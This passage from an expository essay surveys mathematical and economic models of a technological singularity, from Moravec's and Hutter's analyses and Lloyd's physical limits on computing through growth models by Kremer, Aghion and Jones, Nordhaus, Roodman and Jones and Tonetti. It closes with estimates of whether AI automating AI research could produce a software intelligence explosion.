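In 1999 Moravec could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W². In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that any power of W above 1 gives an infinity, as Johansen and Sornette had stressed. The table compares the main cases from both notes, assuming that computers do all the research and W starts at 1.

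| Link between speed and knowledge | Knowledge W at time t | When W becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| V = W | e^t | never |
| V = W(1 + ln W) | e^(e^t − 1) | never |
| V = W(1 + ln W)² | e^(t/(1 − t)) | t = 1 |
| V = W^1.01 | (100/(100 − t))^100 | t = 100 |
| V = W² | 1/(1 − t) | t = 1 |
| V = e^W | 1 − ln(1 − 2.72t) | t = 0.37 |

The second row is a double exponential, in the same class as Ord's curves between exponential growth and blow-up. At t = 5, the first row has reached 148, while the second has reached a number with 65 digits. Squaring the logarithm makes the second curve reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec also multiplied the second link by further factors, each a logarithm of the one before, and the curves stayed finite. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 made them reach infinity again.

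The results in the table depend both on the link between knowledge and speed and on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed. Hal Finney, who had worked out similar equations himself, doubted this assumption in 1999. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Suppose that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional only to the square root of computing speed. Moravec's model with V = W² then gives exponential growth instead of an infinity. His model with V = e^W still gives an infinity, though a later one, because the square root of an exponential is another exponential. The list member who quoted Finney complained more generally that people doing such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

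Ray Kurzweil discussed the equations with Moravec and Vinge, according to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010). Kurzweil argued that a network of n people is worth n log n, because each user gains only a little when the network doubles in size. This corresponds to the double exponential in the second row of the table. He ruled out faster growth mainly because he found infinite information unlikely. But that only shows that a faster law must fail at some point, and the law could still hold for decades before then.

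Sandberg also found a weak point in Kurzweil's equations, in which computing resources grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge brought in even slightly more resources, which seems likely, the equations would also reach infinity in a finite time.

### Faster minds and better minds

Marcus Hutter called Yudkowsky's ever-shorter doublings the most compelling argument for a singularity, and traced the idea to Solomonoff. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he defined a singularity as an infinite change in something observable within a finite time, and asked who would observe it.

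Hutter imagined a virtual world whose inhabitants, the insiders, are software. Outsiders are people watching from the physical world. If the computers speed up the whole virtual world evenly, including the insiders and their clocks, the insiders notice nothing. On Yudkowsky's schedule, they would see computers double in speed every two years, just as people did before them, and this would go on forever, although only four years would pass for the outsiders.

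They could detect the change only by observing the outside world. After twenty doublings, one second outside would feel to them like twelve days. People there would seem slower and slower but, as Hutter remarked, not dumber. He compared this with a fall into a black hole, although the roles are reversed. The falling astronaut reaches the singularity in a finite time, while a distant observer never sees the astronaut cross the horizon.

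Outsiders would see the speed but would soon lose track of what it was producing. For a while they could record events in the virtual world and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their recorders would be too slow. The insiders would also have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Hutter doubted that outsiders would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

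So a speed explosion could happen without anybody, inside or outside, experiencing an intelligence explosion. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, makes a similar objection using the example of a dog, which Vinge had also used. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes Walsh's argument, a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

Hutter thought the effect of extra computing on individual intelligence depends on how it is used. If it adds more inhabitants, each one stays as limited as before, although a larger society may invent things faster. If it speeds up the inhabitants but not their surroundings, they can think longer about each observation and should decide better. But they also receive less information for each hour of thought, so the benefit may be limited. Hutter considered speed and intelligence at least partly related, since many programs give better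 answers when they have more time.

He also considered whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player who never loses cannot improve, even with a faster computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though calculating it is far beyond any existing machine. Hutter and Shane Legg had defined a general measure of intelligence as an agent's average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Scores range from 0 to 1, and AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can fully run, has the highest possible score.

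Changing the scale can make a score with a maximum go to infinity. Suppose a chess program's score I rises steadily from 0 to 1, the score for perfect play, over one year. On the scale 1/(1 − I), it scores 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven, and infinity at the end of the year. Hutter called this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion, because the program has only gone from nearly perfect to perfect. An infinity in computer speed is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, since anyone can count operations per second.

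### How many doublings physics allows

Physics limits that count. As Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe*, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) applied this to a one-kilogram computer that uses all of its mass as energy for computation, and got a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

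Hutter put the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is 5.4 × 10³⁴ times the higher figure, so a computer of that mass that started out as fast as a brain could double its speed 115 times before reaching the limit, or 119 times if it started from the lower figure. At one doubling every two years, that would take more than two centuries.

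The practical limit is surely lower. Lloyd's computer would be at about a billion degrees and would look, in his words, "like a small piece of the Big Bang". His operations are also simpler than the arithmetic steps in Hutter's estimate, which removes perhaps another ten doublings. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of about a thousand, which removes ten more. For a more realistic machine that stores its data in atomic nuclei, the paper estimates about 10³⁹ operations a second, or 76 to 80 doublings above the brain.

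Any of these limits rules out Yudkowsky's infinity but still allows most of the growth he described. Seventy-six doublings multiply speed by about 10²³, and on his schedule the last one finishes a tiny fraction of a second before the four years end.

The schedule itself would fail much earlier. Its 59th doubling would have to finish in 0.2 billionths of a second, too little time for any signal, even at the speed of light, to cross a computer ten centimetres wide. Factories would have stopped keeping up long before that, so the time it takes to build a computer matters more than the limits on computing.

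Once computers reached the limit for each kilogram, they could still grow by using more matter. Hutter called this an outward explosion and thought it much more dangerous to people than an inward one, because the expanding machines would compete with people for resources. But this growth could not stay exponential for long. Sandberg points out that the volume reachable in a time t grows at most as t³, since nothing travels faster than light, so each doubling of the volume takes longer than the last.

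### Sandberg's nine singularities

The literal infinity has had few defenders. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- the arrival of superintelligence
- a limit to prediction
- a shift to a new form of organization
- a crisis caused by growing complexity
- the midpoint of a logistic curve, where progress starts to slow
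- infinite progress in a finite time

He wrote that few people, if any, considered the last one plausible. He named one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted infinite information at the end of a collapsing universe.

Some of the alternatives don't need acceleration. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machines improve by the same amount every year but start far below people. If people's abilities range from 1,000 to 1,020 points and machines gain ten points a year from zero, machines take a century to reach the least able person and two more years to reach the most able. People who paid little attention to differences among weak machines would think that progress had suddenly accelerated.

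The logistic meaning of "singularity" is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. One author whom Sandberg cites fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and placed the midpoint in 1925, so the singularity in physics would be long past.

Some attempts to find the singularity in history also use shrinking series. Gerald Hawkins proposed a formula for the dates of fundamental changes in human thinking, in which each interval is a quarter of the one before. It gives 1543, 1926 and 2021, then infinitely many more changes before the end of 2053. As Sandberg points out, he based it on only five data points. Yudkowsky at least gives a mechanism for his series, so people can argue about whether it would work.

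Like Johansen and Sornette, Sandberg took an infinity in a model as a sign of a coming change rather than a reason to reject the model. His main criticism was the "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He classed Moravec's equations, like Solomonoff's, as models of accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress, but not of an intelligence explosion. He thought modeling one might be both the most important problem in the field and the hardest, because it seems to require either understanding minds better than human ones or at least putting limits on how fast they could improve.

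## Economists' models of explosive growth

Economists who study growth separately arrived at the same kind of infinity, starting from a difference between ideas and objects. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at the same time, but only one can use a given plough. If the population doubles, there are twice as many possible inventors, and each person still gets the full use of every invention.

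### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer built a model with two links. In the first, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the level of technology, A, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population, p. This rate is gp, where g measures how inventive people are.

The second link comes from Thomas Malthus. Output is Ap^α, with α below 1 because the land is fixed and extra workers add less and less. Whenever technology raises income above a certain level, people have more surviving children until income falls back to it. Output per person, Ap^(α−1), therefore stays constant, so the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Combining the links gives

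dp/dt = (g/(1 − α))p².

This is almost exactly the law that von Foerster fitted in 1960, with a mechanism added. Kremer tested it on population estimates going back a million years. The last column of the table uses the slope he found, about half a percentage point of yearly growth for each billion people.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth (percent a year) | Growth from Kremer's slope |
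|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0021 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changed, but the share fell to 62 percent. Starting from the population of 1960, his slope gives an infinite population in 2023, three years before von Foerster's date. Kremer noted that his equation would produce an infinite population if couples had not begun to have fewer children.

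Kremer also tested the model in a way that did not depend on the timing of growth. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans arrived. Kremer set the model's one free constant to match the Old World and compared the model's predictions for the other regions with estimates for about 1500.

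| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0013 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer put the odds of five regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 120.

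Those odds assume that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect. But a larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would favour the same order. The model also puts population density in the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimated figure. The test is decent evidence that larger regions progressed faster, but weaker evidence that they did so because they had more inventors.

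Kremer's fuller model ends its own explosion much as Alexander's account does: incomes rise, couples have fewer children, and population growth slows. For what happens to technology after that, he used an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = gp^ψA^φ.

Here φ (phi) measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further discovery, and ψ (psi) measures how much additional people contribute to it. If φ is below 1 and the population grows at a constant rate n, technology approaches exponential growth at the rate ψn/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2, the values Kremer worked out, population growth of 1 percent a year gives technological growth of 2 percent a year.

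The same values lead to an infinity if extra output turns into extra people. So one equation for ideas can explain both the long acceleration of the past and the steady growth of rich countries since, if extra output stopped increasing the population. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives this explanation and dates the change to the late 19th century.

### When machines do the research

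Machines could restore the feedback, as Alexander argued. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered an economy in which machines do all the research and people still produce all the goods. If K is the stock of machines, L the fixed number of workers and s the share of output that people invest, then, leaving wear and tear aside,

dA/dt = KA^φ

dK/dt = sLA.

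These equations are the repaired version of Solomonoff's with different letters. K replaces his research community, A replaces his computing per dollar, and φ is 1 − b, where b measures how quickly research gets harder. The infinity occurs if φ is above zero, that is, if b is below 1. Estimates from Bloom and colleagues give φ = 0.8 for chips and φ = −2 for the whole American economy. If φ is −2, automating research is not enough to make output infinite.

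But machines could also produce goods, including more machines. Aghion and colleagues analysed this with a formula in which α is the share of production tasks that machines do and β is their share of research tasks. If better technology raises output in proportion, the condition for an infinity is

β/((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose technology improves by 1 percent. The extra output is used to build more machines, which produce more output, until the stock of machines has risen by 1/(1 − α) percent. Those machines do enough extra research to support a further rise in technology, whose percentage equals the left-hand side of the condition. If that is more than 1 percent, each round adds a larger percentage than the last.

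If φ is −2 and machines do all the research, they must also do more than two-thirds of production for output to become infinite. If they do the same share of research and production, that share must be more than three-quarters. Output can therefore become infinite even if people still do some of the work and ideas are getting harder to find quite quickly.

This result holds, but its published proof had a mistake in the last step. Jones marked the mistake in his own copy of the chapter and credited Phil Trammell with finding it and supplying a correct proof. He later added a link to another proof, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he called elegant.

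Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion:

- **Type I:** the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date.
- **Type II:** output becomes infinite at a finite date.

A Type I explosion occurs if machines do all the production but technology keeps improving at a fixed rate. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year and accumulating more machines initially adds another 5 percentage points to annual growth. The machines' contribution is proportional to how good they are, so it doubles every 35 years. Output grows by 7 percent a year at first, 12 percent after 35 years, 22 percent after 70 and 42 percent after 105. If machines take over research too, technology also improves at an increasing rate, and the explosion becomes Type II.

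The chapter classifies Kurzweil's forecast as Type I and Vinge's as Type II. The first classification fits, but the second is doubtful because Vinge gave no equation.

### If only one input becomes unlimited

The condition above assumes that enough of one input can make up for a shortage of any other. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers shift the mix towards an input when its price falls by 1 percent relative to the other's.

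Suppose output needs both thinking and physical work, and each accounts for half of all spending at the start. Machines then multiply the amount of thinking while the amount of physical work stays the same. The table shows the resulting output, which starts at 1.

| Amount of thinking | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
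| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2/(1/T + 1), where T is the amount of thinking. As T grows, 1/T approaches zero and output approaches 2. A superintelligence that thought infinitely fast would only double output, unless it also found a way to get more physical work done.

Thinking would also become so cheap that, by the time its amount had risen a hundredfold, it would account for only about 1 percent of spending. William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, in which industries that improve quickly shrink as a share of the economy and spending moves to those that improve slowly. Agriculture is the standard example of an industry that has shrunk this way.

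Aghion and colleagues think some inputs to production may be hard to improve, however intelligent machines become. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but the efficiency of power plants rose only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much further it can rise. Discoveries may also run out, and they compare research with fishing, where AI could be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond".

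Their last objection concerns incentives. If each invention still needs some human research, somebody has to pay for that research, and an inventor whose product becomes obsolete almost immediately cannot earn the money back. Very fast automated research could therefore discourage human research, and growth would taper off.

Apart from the point about incentives, these objections are stronger against infinite output than against a large rise in output. A bottleneck that capped output at twice its present level would be severe, but one that allowed a thousandfold increase would hardly affect forecasts for this century.

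### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, looked for signs that an explosion had begun. He treated how easily information capital can substitute for labour as the key question. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. The growth of output keeps accelerating even though the rate of innovation stays the same. With an elasticity above 1, the economy can eventually run with hardly any labour, and growth becomes a Type I explosion.

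Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and Overcoming Bias reports that the data contradicted four of them. One of the four was that productivity growth would be speeding up, but it was slowing down. Another was that capital's share of income would be approaching 100 percent. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity would not come before 2100.

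More recent figures for the capital share are mixed. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put it at 33 percent for American private business in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. The share is rising, as in the singularity model, but at that pace it would not reach 100 percent until around 2170. Meanwhile, the share of income going to computers and other information technology has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent. This fall is stronger evidence against Nordhaus's model, because if information capital replaced labour easily, buyers would spend a larger share of income on it as it got cheaper.

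All of these tests look for an explosion that builds up gradually in the national accounts. They would miss one that began only when machines crossed some threshold of ability.

### Roodman's random history

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated that output at the start of that period was $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices, from four million people living on $400 each. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion.

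He included random shocks in the model. The economy tends to grow faster as it gets bigger, but the shocks push it up or down, and early ones have lasting effects. Some of the simulated histories exploded before 3000 BC, and others had not exploded by AD 5000. For histories that started in 10,000 BC, the median explosion date was 1527. When he started them from the actual output of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Johansen and Sornette had reached a similar date, 2052 plus or minus ten years, from their study of population and economic growth.

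Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity possible rather than inevitable. But for histories that started in 2019, the chance of never exploding was 1 in 10^69. So small a probability mainly shows how rigid the equation is. The figure holds only if the model has the right structure, and the chance that it doesn't is vastly greater than 1 in 10^69.

He tested the model's structure by fitting the model to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with the resulting simulations. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low relative to the simulations.

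Roodman argued that the infinity follows naturally from standard growth theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. In one generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People can then invest four times as much, so each stock rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. In the next generation it reaches 1,764.

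In Robert Solow's standard growth model of the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, which prevents explosive growth. Solow joked that it was one thing for a quantity to pass every limit eventually and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman replied that his own example would not reach infinity by Christmas either, since each generation takes time. Real inventions also take time to spread, and Ord's theorem implies that such delays rule out a true infinity.

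When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He therefore took the infinity as a sign of instability, because an economy whose growth rate rises with its size could grow explosively or collapse, and is unlikely to settle at a steady 2 or 3 percent. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median date of 2047 and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

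This reading is more believable than the date, but both rely on Roodman's assumption that extra output increases the supply of labour, which is no longer true of human labour. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models with diminishing returns to research are consistent with the steady growth since 1880. They predict a new acceleration only if output starts to increase the supply of researchers again. The case for an explosion this century therefore depends on what machines can do, which ten thousand years of data can't show.

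### Weak links

Kremer also helped develop the main argument against an explosion. In the same year as his population paper, he published a theory of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 even though its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains how Jones applies this idea of weak links to AI.

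Jones and Tonetti derived a simple formula for its effect. Suppose that the tasks which now earn a share S of all income become unlimited and nothing else changes. If the elasticity of substitution is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − S))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

They take σ to be 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited supplies of all the mental work that people could do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19 percent. These results are sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.5, unlimited mental work would raise output by 50 percent, and if it were 0.75, output would more than triple.

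The formula leaves out the most important thing mental work might do, which is to discover how to automate the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti include this in a larger model, where automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They ran the model with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
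|---|---|---|
| Growth a year | 2.5 percent by 2075 | more than 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13 percent above the old trend | already infinite, unless people must always do some tasks |
| Strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The last row matters if the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth then settles at a constant rate if the feedback is below 1 and becomes infinite if it is above 1. A value of 0.95 is too close to 1 for anyone to be sure which side the real economy is on. Under both assumptions, there is an infinity if machines eventually do every task and none if people must do 3 percent of tasks forever.

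In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for the next 75 years under these different endings. Whether an equation contains an infinity can therefore make almost no difference to the growth that anyone alive today will see.

Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines had taken over since 1950. No such statistics exist, so they asked ChatGPT for an estimate, which they describe as a "heroic measurement". On that estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points. Their finding that weak links slow the explosion is more secure than any of the dates, because it follows from an elasticity well below 1.

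Most critics accept the logic of weak links but dispute the pace. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the pace of automation. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but think high confidence in it is unjustified.

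Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a much earlier singularity in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. In their model, research in one industry helps research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In one simulation, machines do all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

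The six-year forecast depends on machines taking over software research completely. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that automation spreads through the economy at a pace based on its history. This difference explains much of the gap between the two forecasts, and past growth rates cannot show which assumption is right.

### What ordinary growth can refute

Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that American growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones and Tonetti report that productivity in private business, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rose an average of 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Meanwhile, an ordinary desktop now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist.

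This record is strong evidence against the idea that computing can easily replace everything else. Suppose computers initially earn 3 percent of income and then become 100 million times more plentiful, while nothing else changes. With an elasticity of 2, output would rise about 90,000-fold. With an elasticity of 1 it would rise by 74 percent, and with 0.5 by 3 percent. At the actual growth rate of 2 percent a year, output grows 2.7-fold in fifty years, and much of that growth has other causes. Both 0.5 and 1 are consistent with this growth, but the falling share of income going to computers favours the lower figure.

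Recent growth also counts against Roodman's date of 2047. His smooth curve puts world output at $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. The yearly growth rate on such a curve is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left, which gives 6.4 percent for 2019 and nearly 9 percent for now. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent a year, and it is growing far more slowly than 9 percent now. A curve of the same shape that matched growth of 3 percent would reach infinity 60 years from now.

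Growth in 2030 will provide a similar test of the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which puts it above 6 percent. If growth is still 2 percent then, either machines across the economy are not improving as they did in the computer industry, or their improvement is not raising output. The slower simulation is nearly impossible to refute this way, because its growth rate is only 2.5 percent in 2075. Steady growth today does not refute Davidson and colleagues either, because their six years begin only when machines do all software research.

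A year or two of fast growth would not confirm an explosion either. Building a data centre adds to output before its computers have done any work. A construction boom could therefore raise growth for several years without speeding up discovery, and growth would fall back when the building stopped.

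## Models of AI doing AI research, 2013–2026

I. J. Good tacitly assumed that each machine's improvement on its designer would not shrink too fast from one generation to the next. Nobody could test this assumption in 1965. Since 2013, researchers have expressed it as a number, and by 2025 some had estimated that number.

### Returns on reinvested thought

Sandberg had complained in 2010 about the lack of models of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) responded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with a question borrowed from economics. A machine can invest its thinking in more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more, and he asked how large the return on that investment is.

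Like Turing, he used a nuclear pile as an illustration, but he gave figures for a real one. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction at the University of Chicago. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products, and without them each neutron would have led to fewer than one more on average. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough for an average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

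The delay matters for AI too. A machine that designs better chips has to wait for somebody to build factories, but one that rewrites its own software can use the result almost at once. Yudkowsky thought feedback through software could produce an explosion even if feedback through hardware was slow.

He described three possible worlds. In the first, each step forward takes exponentially more computing, so a machine that invests work w gets back only log w. A million units of work return about 14, and adding those 14 to the investment raises the next return by only about 0.00001, so self-improvement stalls. In the second, the return is slightly above one, and AI gradually speeds up an economy to which billions of people also contribute. In the third, the return is far above one, and a single machine rapidly surpasses everyone else.

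Yudkowsky's evidence for the third came from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to get exponentially harder to find. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also covers only half of the loop. Natural selection did the searching, so the fossils can't show how much a better brain would help find the next one, though they may show how hard better brains are to find.

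He did not estimate the return himself. He proposed that each side write down its curve, so that people could check which curves the historical record ruled out.

### Hanson's toolmakers

Yudkowsky tentatively attributed the second world to Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 exchanges, which Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving each other, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until the tools are good enough to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

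Hanson thought one real team had come close to trying it. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of almost everyone else. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

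Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about how quickly a team's output became an input to its own work, and using a mouse doesn't change the user's brain. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't remove Hanson's objection, because a self-improving AI would also need the thousands of small insights. If it can run thousands of copies of itself, it might supply them, but we can't learn from Engelbart's case whether it would do so faster than they become harder to find.

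### The condition r > 1

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of computers gets done with it, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. The standard equation is

dS/dt = aS^(1−b)E^m,

where a is a constant. As in the repaired version of Solomonoff's equations, b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and m, which was λ there, measures how much extra effort speeds up research.

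Now suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed set of computers. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the research effort, so E is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = aS^(1+m−b),

with a different constant a. As in Solomonoff's case, growth is hyperbolic if m is greater than b. Writing r for m/b, the condition is r > 1.

The ratio r is useful because people can estimate it before any machine does research. While humans do the work, research effort grows at a roughly steady percentage rate. By the reasoning that gave b for chips, software efficiency then grows r times as fast. If effort doubles every 24 months and efficiency doubles every 20, r is 1.2. The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when the total effort ever spent on it doubles.

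The table assumes that m is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 1,500 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 4.8 months | 5.6 months |
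| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.52 months | 2.54 months |

The equation reaches infinity if r is 1.2 but not if it is 0.8, though either value gives a thousandfold improvement in about two years or less. The difference between 0.4 and 0.8 would matter far more to people living through the improvement, even though neither value leads to infinity. A lower m with the same r would make the changes from one doubling to the next more gradual, without affecting whether the equation reaches infinity.

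### What the estimates say

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They asked what would happen if AI systems could handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing new systems, while the stock of computers stayed the same. They argued that the feedback might well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

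Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That range includes every row of the table, from a process that stalls for centuries to one that finishes in a few months. The median is only slightly above 1, so the outcome remains largely uncertain.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers depend heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made in 2024. Those estimates compare how fast software in a field improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. They give an r of about 0.8 for computer chess and about 1.4 for image recognition, where progress is measured by how much less computing a program needs to reach the same accuracy. If m is 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and a third for the American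 economy as a whole, so software seems to lie between the two.

Language models matter most, but they are not among these fields, and AI companies do not publish full records of how many people improved them, how hard those people worked or how much each improvement contributed. Efficiency figures also miss new abilities. If research lets a program do something its predecessor could not do with any amount of computing, the true r is higher than those figures suggest. But researchers in these fields also had better computers every year, so part of the apparent return on their effort may be a return on hardware.

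The explosion has to end even if r starts above 1, because any given job has a most efficient possible program. As software approaches that limit, improvements get harder to find and r falls. Once r drops below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

For example, suppose the limit is a hundred billion times the starting efficiency, or about 36 doublings away, and r falls in a straight line to zero as efficiency approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after six doublings, when research is going only about 45 percent faster than at the start, and research slows down from there. If r starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for 26 doublings, and research ends up going ten thousand times faster before it starts to slow. Research speed never becomes infinite in either case, but the second acceleration lasts through most of the available doublings.

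Davidson and Houlden ran simulations in which the main unknowns were how much software progress speeds up as soon as AI takes over the research, the value of r, and the distance to the limit. They concluded that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into one year, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten. Such a speedup is finite and smaller than Good or Yudkowsky had in mind, though it would still make the technology hard to keep up with.

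### The experiments need computers

The most serious objection to this argument is that AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to test its ideas, and a software explosion, by definition, adds no new computers to test them on.

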